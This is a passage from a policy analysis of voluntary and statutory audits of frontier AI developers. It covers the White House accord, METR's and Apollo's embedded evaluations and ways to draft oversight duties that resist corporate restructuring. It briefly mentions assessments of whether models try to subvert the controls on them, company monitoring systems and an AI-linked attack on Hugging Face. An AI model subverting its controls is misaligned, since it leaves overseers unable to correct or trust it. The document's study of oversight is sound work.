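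On December 3 the White House added dates, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, so a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that day too. This weaker wording matters because the accord gives nobody else the job of making management act on an auditor's findings.

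The accord might still be enforceable indirectly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break such a public promise. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date would be easier to enforce this way than a statement about what companies should do. But the FTC would have to be willing to sue, and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

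The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also worries that officials could punish a company they dislike with little justification, because the accord doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. A statute that set the duty and the penalty would protect the companies too.

### Who has been hired, and on what terms

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluators before the accord. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12. The accord therefore can't be the only reason for what these two companies did next. The other four signatories have until the end of December to hire an auditor.

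Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR had begun work at the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

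METR is the only evaluator with these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside assessment at Anthropic. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but may publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including the biology nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio has published its own reports on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so an evaluator's freedom depends partly on the contract it works under.

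On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares two of these pilot assessments with METR's work at Anthropic. In the table, "alignment" means the extent to which a model acts as its developers intend.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
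| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Selected models, tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
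| Publication | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers bad behavior by models in a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but it depends on further agreement about its scope.

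Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

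Apollo can publish what approved employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo could not get logs that proved this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo's report could disclose the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but could not include the engineer's account.

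Voluntary auditors may also have too little time. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones is critical of OpenAI, which its parent organization has sued, but the researchers acknowledged these limits in their own report. Four months is much better than six days, but it is still short for a company that trains models all year.

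### How much assurance these audits give

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels, the auditor gets more private information and relies less on what the company says. At the highest, checking is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers generally, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

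On that scale, Transluce's six-week pilot is at the bottom. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is probably closer to the second level, because METR can look across the company and talk to staff about what it finds. Neither is near the top, because an evaluator with an employee's access can still miss whatever the company hides from its employees, and six people can't monitor all the work of several thousand.

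The accord has no such scale. An auditor who spent two weeks reading documents and one who spent a year inside the company would both count as an "independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI said its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought this plausible, even though he found the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. A legislator who knows only that a company has hired an independent auditor knows very little about what the auditor can detect.

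### Conflicts of interest among hired evaluators

Money seems to be the smaller problem for the nonprofit evaluators, although critics of company-funded audits usually raise it first. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it equipment and desks. METR also generally refuses payment from developers. Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no shares in the company it evaluates and not depending on that company financially or operationally.

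Commercial evaluators may have conflicts of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a report that frightened its clients could hurt that business. But a firm of its size can afford to lose one client, while a small nonprofit or new specialist auditor may not be able to. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

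Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, may not be an overseer. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, to help them monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire is still a poor example of an outside check, because its job is to improve OpenAI's product and it might have become an OpenAI subsidiary.

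Evaluators who take no fee are rewarded with access instead. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect releases, though they have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, much as bankruptcy directors have a reason to please the lawyers who may recommend them for the next board. Nothing suggests that Transluce has softened its work, and it described the restrictions candidly in its announcement. But a stricter rule on fees would not remove the incentive.

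Each member of Transluce's embedded staff also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security and confidentiality risks and for conflicts of interest. Any company that gives external auditors access to unreleased models has to do some screening like this, even if the auditors are required by law. But a company could use a security check to keep out its most persistent critics, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

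Evaluators have tried to limit these problems by insisting on the right to describe the restrictions placed on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It will report its working conditions under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed. Readers can then give less weight to a favorable finding if the evaluator had little access.

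Disclosure works less well for models OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce can't publish results about them. The public would learn nothing from this pilot about a model like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report, and Transluce can bring disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Whether this helps depends on the committee's members, who are part-time.

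OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this could also discourage other employees from being frank with the new assessors, whether or not the company had good grounds. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason for the dismissals concerned information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. The three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

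OpenAI's protocols may be stricter than the law in one respect. They include "cool off periods" as well as conflict disclosures, while neither the Illinois act nor the House bill has a waiting period.

### Whether a hired evaluator could satisfy a legal duty

The Illinois act lets a developer choose its own auditor, so Anthropic could retain METR for its first required audit in 2028. METR already reviews Anthropic's safety practices and has access at least as good as the act would require. It would also have to make the act's finding on compliance, a modest addition to its present work.

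OpenAI's pilots would need much more to qualify as the required audit. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is an Illinois auditor's job. Apollo might find that a model had tried to subvert its controls, which would be important but wouldn't show whether OpenAI had followed those practices and commitments. OpenAI could hire Apollo again in 2028 for a different assignment, but it couldn't submit the pilot's reports as its audit.

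The House bill's compliance audit is similar to the one in Illinois, but an IVO's license depends on independence from the whole AI industry. Accenture would probably struggle to meet that test. Even METR might have to change how it works, because its use of developers' products is subsidized. In Europe, a voluntary evaluator can already help a developer comply, since the companies that signed the Code of Practice promised to use qualified outsiders.

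No law now accepts the accord in place of a required audit. The accord is a joint statement that requires nothing, so it can't qualify under the Illinois act's exception for equivalent federal rules. A federal agency would first have to issue a document that imposes requirements, and Illinois would have to judge them good enough.

The administration's other voluntary framework governs the federal review of frontier models under an executive order of June 2. It has the further problem that it was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. A state can't sensibly designate a framework as equivalent to its own law if it can't read the framework.

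Congress could give the accord much the same effect without mentioning it. If Congress overrode state audit laws and created no federal audit requirement, only the voluntary auditors would remain.

### Whether pledges delay legislation

Eastland described the accord as an attempt to sidestep new rules. Duball called it a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. A milder remedy has stopped a bill before. A House subcommittee dropped its 1940 proposal to limit Chapter XI after a Supreme Court decision provided such a remedy.

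Nobody has shown that the accord has had this effect. Congress was divided before September. The day after the signing, Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the failure of earlier legislative ideas on fast-moving technology and "elusive" consensus, neither of which has anything to do with pledges. In November, Representative Trahan proposed strengthening the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that the accord had not satisfied the bill's sponsors. The better test will come in 2027, when the new Congress can decide whether six hired auditors are enough.

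OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in July 2023, and the number of signatories later grew to 16. The commitments included internal and external security testing. No federal audit requirement followed in the next three years, but California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws in that time despite the pledges.

There is stronger evidence that companies can let pledges fade. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories after the November 2024 election whether they would keep their promises under Trump. Only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they had abandoned their promises. Earlier that year, MIT Technology Review had found progress on adversarial testing, cybersecurity and watermarking, but less on public reporting of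 what models can do and on ways for outsiders to report problems. FedScoop cautions that companies might have done the successful parts without the pledge. If so, the pledge had the least effect on work that companies had little reason of their own to do.

Anthropic provides a clearer case of withdrawal. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to stop even if competitors did not. It did not need approval from a regulator or court. That November, a critical statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones overtake it. But this is also a reason not to rely on voluntary promises, since any of them becomes harder to keep when rivals have made no similar promise or have broken it. A required audit applies to every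 developer above the threshold, while the accord applies to only six. The Cato Institute, which favors the accord, concedes that a new laboratory could ignore it.

Altman's pledge shrank faster, from "employee-like access" to OpenAI's much narrower November pilots in about nine weeks. OpenAI may yet close the gap, as it says it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A company that wanted to make its promise harder to withdraw could write it into its published safety framework. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that committed to an annual outside audit in its framework and then skipped it could face a penalty. The company could still revise the framework first, but it would have to do so in public.

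### Whether they prepare the ground for a law

Safety frameworks show how a voluntary practice can become a legal duty. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers, and Illinois followed. Legislators could describe the duty in detail because companies had already published examples.

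Those voluntary frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues graded them in December 2025 on how they identified, analyzed and reduced risks, and how they governed the whole process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not specify how capable a model would have to become before the company paused development. The companies kept their promise to publish frameworks, but they decided how much to include. The Illinois act mostly left that choice to them, so making frameworks compulsory did not by itself make them stricter.

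National Law Review suggests that the accord might become a starting point for audit legislation, with Congress or regulators adding standards for independence, testing and reporting. The Cato Institute favors letting developers continue to choose their own auditors, arguing that this avoids the usual faults of government licensing and lets audit methods change with the technology. If Congress codified the accord as written, a developer could comply by hiring a friendly auditor for a short, private review.

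Compared with waiting for a law, voluntary auditing starts sooner and trains evaluators. METR began work at Anthropic more than 14 months before the Illinois duty starts. Few organizations know how to examine a frontier developer from inside, and evaluators are now learning what access they need, how long the work takes and where companies resist. That experience could make a legal duty take effect earlier, because under the House bill the duty to hire an IVO can't begin until someone qualifies for a license. In Europe, a larger supply of evaluators would make it harder for a company to claim that it had searched and found no one.

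Companies also gain from this early period because the contracts they negotiate now may become the standard terms. Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't decline to keep them on. If legislators start from the METR contract, the auditor will already have broad access and freedom to publish, and they will mainly need to make it harder to dismiss. If they start from OpenAI's pilots, they will also have to widen the auditor's access in almost every respect. Transluce, which agreed to one of those pilots, wrote that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight.

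## Ways to write an oversight duty that survives restructuring

Most of the moves that worked for Larch, the invented developer, depend on a few words in the Illinois act or the FRONTIER Act, which legislators can change. American banking law has the longest record of such amendments. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 put companies that own banks under Federal Reserve supervision and kept them out of most other businesses. Over the next three decades, companies kept finding ways to own a bank without meeting the act's definitions, and Congress rewrote the definitions in 1970 and 1987. But wording broad enough to cover a company that is dodging a duty usually also covers some that aren't.

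### Counting whole groups by control

The 1956 act covered companies that controlled two or more banks, usually by holding at least 25% of the voting shares of each. A company with one bank was exempt, which mattered little while most such companies were small. In the late 1960s the largest banks began using the exemption. A bank would create a parent company, and its shareholders would swap their shares for shares in the parent, which could then buy businesses the bank could not own. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, did this in 1968. By 1970, one-bank holding companies controlled roughly a third of the country's bank deposits.

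Congress ended the exemption that year. It also let the Federal Reserve treat a company as controlling a bank if the Fed found, after a hearing, that the company had a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. A company that held 24% of the shares and got the rest of its power from a contract could therefore no longer be sure of escaping regulation.

Both AI texts count affiliates, but neither defines control, and the House bill's definition of an affiliate arguably leaves out a direct parent. Two sentences would fix both problems:

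> An affiliate is any entity that directly or indirectly controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it. Control is the power to direct an entity's management or policies through votes, contract, financing or any other means.

The main drawback of this wording is that investors may not know whether they control a laboratory. Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of a laboratory with $30 million in sales, supplies nearly all its computing power and can veto a move to a competitor. The cloud company might control the laboratory under this wording, and the laboratory would then have to add the cloud company's revenue to its own. Investors in banks faced similar uncertainty for decades before the Federal Reserve published a full set of presumptions in 2020. These depend on whether an investor holds more than 5%, 10%, 15% or 25% of a bank's voting shares and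 on what other ties it has. An AI statute could include simple presumptions from the start, for example that an investor with less than 5% does not have control and one with 25% or more does.

### Using "or" instead of "and"

The 1970 amendments also opened the next gap by defining a bank as an institution that both made commercial loans and took deposits its customers had a legal right to withdraw on demand. The commercial loan condition was reportedly meant to spare a single institution, Boston Safe Deposit and Trust. But any institution that did only one of the two things no longer counted as a bank, so the rules for bank owners did not apply to its owner. In the 1980s, companies such as the conglomerate Gulf and Western and the retailer Sears acquired banks of this kind. These "nonbank banks" still had federal deposit insurance even though their owners kept their other businesses.

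In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to close the gap by reinterpreting both halves of the definition. For instance, it wanted to treat NOW accounts as demand deposits. These worked much like checking accounts, except that the bank could require notice before a withdrawal. Banks almost never did, so in practice customers could get their money at once. The Supreme Court rejected the change without dissent in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial* (1986), because the statute referred to a legal right to withdraw on demand, which NOW customers didn't have. The justices said that if the act was too narrow, Congress would have to change it.

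In 1987 Congress changed the legal definition of a bank to cover any bank with federal deposit insurance, and any other institution that both took deposits payable on demand or by check and made commercial loans. An owner could no longer avoid the definition just by dropping one line of business, because it would have to give up deposit insurance as well. Companies that already owned nonbank banks could keep them, subject to limits on growth.

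The House bill's tiers repeat the mistake of 1970 by requiring both revenue and spending, so they exclude a laboratory that sells nothing. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. He would put a company in the top tier if it passed either test.

However, joining the revenue and spending tests with a plain "or" would cover too many companies. A supermarket group with $60 billion in annual revenue might spend $300 million training one model above 10^26 operations to manage its warehouses. Under King's version, it would need an IVO because its grocery sales alone would pass the revenue test. A better rule would cover any company with very high AI spending, but cover a company with high revenue only if it also spends a substantial amount on AI.

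The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, has a similar weakness. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and, if an operator offers it to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system released in March would have no revenue from the previous year, so a developer that replaced its product every year might stay outside the bill despite billions in sales. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, which would have excluded the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack.

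Exemptions can undo even a careful definition. The 1987 law exempted certain industrial loan companies, state-chartered lenders found mostly in Utah, which then held about $3.8 billion in assets. By 2004 they held more than $140 billion, because investment banks and manufacturers had found they could own one without becoming bank holding companies. In an example Yew and colleagues cite, Japan used a whaling exemption for scientific research to kill about 330 whales a year. If an AI statute exempted research laboratories from its audit, more developers would probably soon organize themselves as research laboratories.

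### Locking the exit

A company can escape even a good definition by changing until it no longer fits. Congress worried about this in 2010. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies during the 2008 crisis, which gave them secure access to Federal Reserve lending, and they could have given up the status once the danger passed. Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which lawyers call the "Hotel California" provision, applies to any company that was a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010, and that took part in the government's main program for buying shares in banks. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it as a systemically important financial company.

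A company can escape the provision only by appealing to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. Zions, a regional bank based in Utah with about $66 billion in assets, appealed in 2018. It wanted to merge its holding company into its bank, which made up nearly the whole business, so that it would no longer have the Federal Reserve as an additional supervisor. The council granted the appeal that September, after considering whether trouble at Zions could threaten the financial system.

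The Zions case doesn't clearly show that section 117 failed, because the bank still answered to two other federal regulators and had to make its case to officials who gave written reasons. Two smaller banks, Bank of the Ozarks and BancorpSouth, dropped their holding companies in 2017 without having to ask the council, because they had less than $50 billion in assets in 2010. Section 117 applies to a fixed list of companies that qualified on one day, so a bank that grew large later can do the same. A similar list of today's AI developers would soon be out of date.

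An AI statute could instead keep any developer that qualifies for its tier there until a regulator approves an application to leave. The House bill's 36-month window already delays an exit a little. If Larch had spent its $12 billion evenly over the window and then stopped, it would take about seven months to fall below the $10 billion threshold. But a developer could keep using a dangerous model long after that.

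The drawback of making the duty hard to leave is that companies will take more care to avoid coming under it. A developer that had spent $9.8 billion might delay a training run if crossing the threshold meant an open-ended commitment, but go ahead if it could leave easily. It would help to set a deadline for deciding applications to leave, and to require that developers be released if they have really closed or shrunk their AI business.

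### Binding successors and derived models

An oversight duty that binds only the original company doesn't help if that company sells everything to a new one. Labor law shows how a continuing duty can follow the business. A textile-dyeing company in Fall River, Massachusetts, closed in 1982. One of its former officers and the president of a major customer formed a new company, bought the plant and machinery, and reopened within months with mostly the same workers. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the new company had to bargain with the old company's union because there was "substantial continuity" between the two businesses. An earlier case had established that a successor does not automatically inherit the old union contract, so the duty to bargain can pass to the buyer without the old contract's terms.

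Emergency orders under the U.S. House of Representatives bill already bind successors and anyone else who knows of an order and helps to get around it. An order also covers versions of the model made by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another, as well as later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs. None of this language appears in section 5(b), which contains the duty to retain an IVO.

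One sentence in section 5(b) could supply what is missing:

> This duty binds any successor or assign from the date of the transfer, and the seller's IVO continues its assessment until the successor retains its own IVO.

A clause that passes the oversight duty to a buyer lowers what the buyer will pay and could complicate the rescue of a failing developer, which is when a buyer may be most useful. The substantial continuity test limits these effects by exempting companies that haven't taken over the business, such as one that only buys a few servers or hires ten engineers.

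The rule for audits should cover fewer derived models than the rule for emergencies. Much public text now comes from AI models, and small developers often train on it, sometimes without knowing. If every model trained largely on a frontier model's outputs counted as a frontier model, a student project could qualify. The audit rule could instead cover only derived models that the original developer or its affiliates make. It would then cover the distilled version that Larch sells while keeping the large model for itself, but not a model that a stranger distilled from Larch's without permission.

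### Making oversight the default

Under the 1938 bankruptcy law, a company had to justify using Chapter X, which came with a trustee, but could use Chapter XI, which had no trustee, without justifying it. An oversight law could instead apply the heavier duty by default and make the company prove that it deserves the lighter one.

Europe's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, works this way. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" with special obligations if one of its services has enough users and the company has either €7.5 billion in annual European revenue or a market value of €75 billion. The company can try to rebut the presumption. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, passed the market-value test and argued that its value came mostly from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in 2024, and ByteDance had to comply while the case went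 on. That same year, Apple and Microsoft persuaded the European Commission not to apply the obligations to iMessage, Bing and two other services, so the presumption seems to be open to rebuttal in practice.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can similarly argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The voluntary Code of Practice is weaker because a signatory first judges for itself whether it can do without outside evaluators. Requiring the AI Office to agree before the model is released would put the burden of proof back on the developer.

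An American statute could require every developer that has trained a frontier model to undergo the full assessment unless the Commerce Department agreed in advance that a compliance audit was enough. Larch would then gain nothing from an ambiguous restructuring, because it would still need an IVO if its status were in doubt. Developers that pose little danger would also have to seek the department's agreement, but an automatic exemption for those that spend, say, less than $1 billion over three years would spare most of them.

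The most demanding default now under discussion is Representative Jayapal's proposed federal charter. Companies would have to renew it every 10 years, and those valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A company allowed only one legal form can't choose another with lighter requirements. But having Congress vote on each large company would expose the decisions to lobbying from both sides. The proposal would also force some developers to restructure, because no chartered company could own both AI systems and the computing infrastructure they run on.

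### Letting a regulator name companies

Formulas miss cases that nobody foresaw, so some laws let officials add companies individually. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a financial company, even one that owns no bank, under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. In 2013 and 2014 the council designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife for this supervision, along with General Electric's finance business, GE Capital.

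By the end of 2018 none of the four was still designated. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge threw out its designation, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost the company. GE Capital sold most of its business to win its release, which shows that designation can change how a company behaves. The council later released the other two. These three cases show how much the power depends on officials willing to use it and able to defend it in court.

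The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no power of this kind. The Commerce Department must review the thresholds every two years, but it can only raise them. King would let the department move the computing threshold in either direction. He also suggests that a model could qualify through high scores on benchmarks that the department picks. Benchmark scores are closer to what legislators care about than a count of operations. However, a developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, but learns the scores only afterwards. Developers can also influence scores, for instance by testing a model without the tools it would normally use.

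The European Commission can already designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and numbers of users, and it can change the threshold itself. An American version might let the Commerce Department designate any developer whose models pose risks comparable to those of top-tier companies' models, after notice, a hearing and a written finding that covers costs. The designation could lapse after two years unless the department renewed it. The MetLife judgment is a reason to specify in the statute how the department must treat costs, so that a court doesn't have to infer it.

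The revisions that Representative Trahan outlined in November partly take this approach. Broadband Breakfast reports that they would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

### A general anti-avoidance rule

All the methods so far depend on someone foreseeing the restructuring. A general anti-avoidance rule does not, because it lets a court disregard an arrangement that follows the letter of a law in order to defeat its purpose. These rules are most common in tax law. Canada's applies when an arrangement produced a tax benefit, obtaining that benefit was one of the main purposes, and the result abuses the provisions involved. Before 2024, the tax benefit had to be the primary purpose.

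The Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), which closely resembled the separation of Larch Research from Larch Sales. A struggling drug company had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law restricts the use of such losses once someone acquires control of the company, which here means holding enough votes to elect the board. An investor, Matco, bought a debt that it could convert into 35% of the voting shares, well short of control. But the contract restricted what the company could do without Matco's consent, and Matco arranged for the company to start a profitable new business that could use the losses. The court held, by seven votes to one, that Matco had obtained the functional equivalent of control and that the company could not use the deductions.

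American drafters would have to put the rule in the statute. In *Dimension Financial*, the Federal Reserve pointed to its power to issue regulations that "prevent evasions" of the Bank Holding Company Act. The justices answered that this let it police conduct within the act's boundaries but not move the boundaries. An AI regulator with a similar power would probably fail for the same reason if it tried to reach a laboratory with no revenue. The duty itself has to extend to the arrangement:

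> If a main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid retaining an auditor or IVO, and frontier model development continues in substance as before, the duty applies as if the arrangement had not taken place.

Businesses object that they can't tell in advance what such a rule forbids. A developer might separate research from sales because investors prefer to fund them separately, and learn two years later that a court considers the split forbidden. A wrong guess could bring a penalty of $1 million a day. The objection is a good one, but a statute can answer much of it by offering binding advance rulings and starting penalties only after the regulator gives written notice that the rule applies. Leaving out penalties would repeat the weakness of section 328, under which companies in the wrong bankruptcy chapter only had to move to the right one. Since 2024, a taxpayer caught by Canada's rule can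 owe an extra 25% of the tax benefit.

To decide whether a developer has evaded a law, a court needs to know the law's purpose. The Illinois threshold of $500 million presumably exists to spare smaller companies. If a developer subtracts a cloud company's share from its revenue and reports $490 million, a judge could reasonably find either that it has defeated the act's purpose or that it falls below the threshold legislators chose. A sentence explaining the purpose of each threshold would help more than a longer list of forbidden arrangements.

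### Who appoints the overseer, and what the company gets in return

A developer that must keep an overseer can still try to weaken oversight by choosing a lenient one, since both AI texts let the developer choose.

The best evidence on changing who hires the auditor comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state regulator. For randomly selected plants, the experiment assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard than auditors hired by the plants themselves, and the plants then polluted less.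 This is unusually direct evidence that auditors report differently when the company they examine doesn't hire them. However, several things changed at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the lottery alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the adequacy of a safety policy.

The House bill could adopt this without much new administration. The Commerce Department would already license the IVOs and collect registration fees from developers, so it could assign each developer an IVO from its list and pay the IVO from a larger fee. With only two or three IVOs, however, assignment would not change much, and a lottery might send a biology specialist to a company whose main risk is hacking.

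The government could also examine models itself. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review covered models before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Gottheimer says that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations. But they could release a model if the government missed its deadline, so understaffing at the agency would weaken the check even if the law stayed the same.

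In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds the same weakness in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. The government evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator ran late. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster to set up than a new private industry, and more independent.

A company is reluctant to leave an oversight regime if leaving means losing a benefit. The 1987 banking law worked partly because few banks would give up deposit insurance to escape a supervisor. Subchapter V, the small-business bankruptcy procedure, also pairs a trustee with terms that owners want. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Developers could choose to submit to private bodies that the government authorizes and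 oversees, and in return they would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

Offering developers liability protection in exchange for accepting independent oversight reduces their incentive to restructure, but a developer that values its privacy more than the protection can decline. Its choice would depend on how much it expects to lose in court, and nobody yet knows how large those losses would be. The protection would also prevent people harmed by a customer's misuse from recovering damages from the developer. A benefit like this therefore works better alongside an oversight duty than in place of one.

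### Regulating companies or regulating models

These choices reflect a dispute about what the law should attach to, and Ball argues for the company. A threshold based on a model's features soon covers far more than the frontier, because models like today's most advanced become ordinary within a few years and small firms can afford to build them. Developers also update their models almost weekly, and future models may learn continually, so it may become hard to tell when one model ends and another begins. Some thresholds written before 2024 missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the original run. A company is a more stable target, and regulating it also covers its security, internal processes and unreleased models. Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan developed this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*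 (2025), where they favor triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development.

Others would base the duty on the model rather than the company. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and a developer can estimate it before training begins. They don't think compute alone should determine a company's obligations. Critics of a company-based approach can also argue that a small firm could produce a dangerous model cheaply, and that a large one makes many harmless models that nobody needs to audit.

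On avoidance, Ball's argument is weaker than it looks. A company may outlast any particular model, but lawyers can divide it, merge it or move its assets in a few months. Developers can also change a model's form, through distillation or training in stages, but that takes technical work and may reduce its performance. A law that applies only to companies therefore needs very good rules on affiliates and successors, while one that applies only to models needs a threshold that someone keeps up to date.

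The American texts combine a threshold for the model with a threshold for the company's size. This addresses Ball's worry about small firms fairly well, since a firm that trains last year's frontier model would owe a few reports but no audit. But a company can escape the oversight duty by falling below either threshold, so both have to be hard to evade.

### Smaller firms and capture

Khan compares audit requirements to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier, and argues that whether they protect established companies depends on where the threshold is and who pays. The lower federal tier starts at $1 billion of spending over three years. If a compliance audit cost $5 million a year, it would add about 1.5% to the costs of a developer that had just qualified, which is a burden but not much of a barrier. Broad rules on control and acquisitions could do more harm.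 If a start-up accepts money from a large investor, the law might count the investor's size as the start-up's own, making it harder for the start-up to raise money than for its larger rivals.

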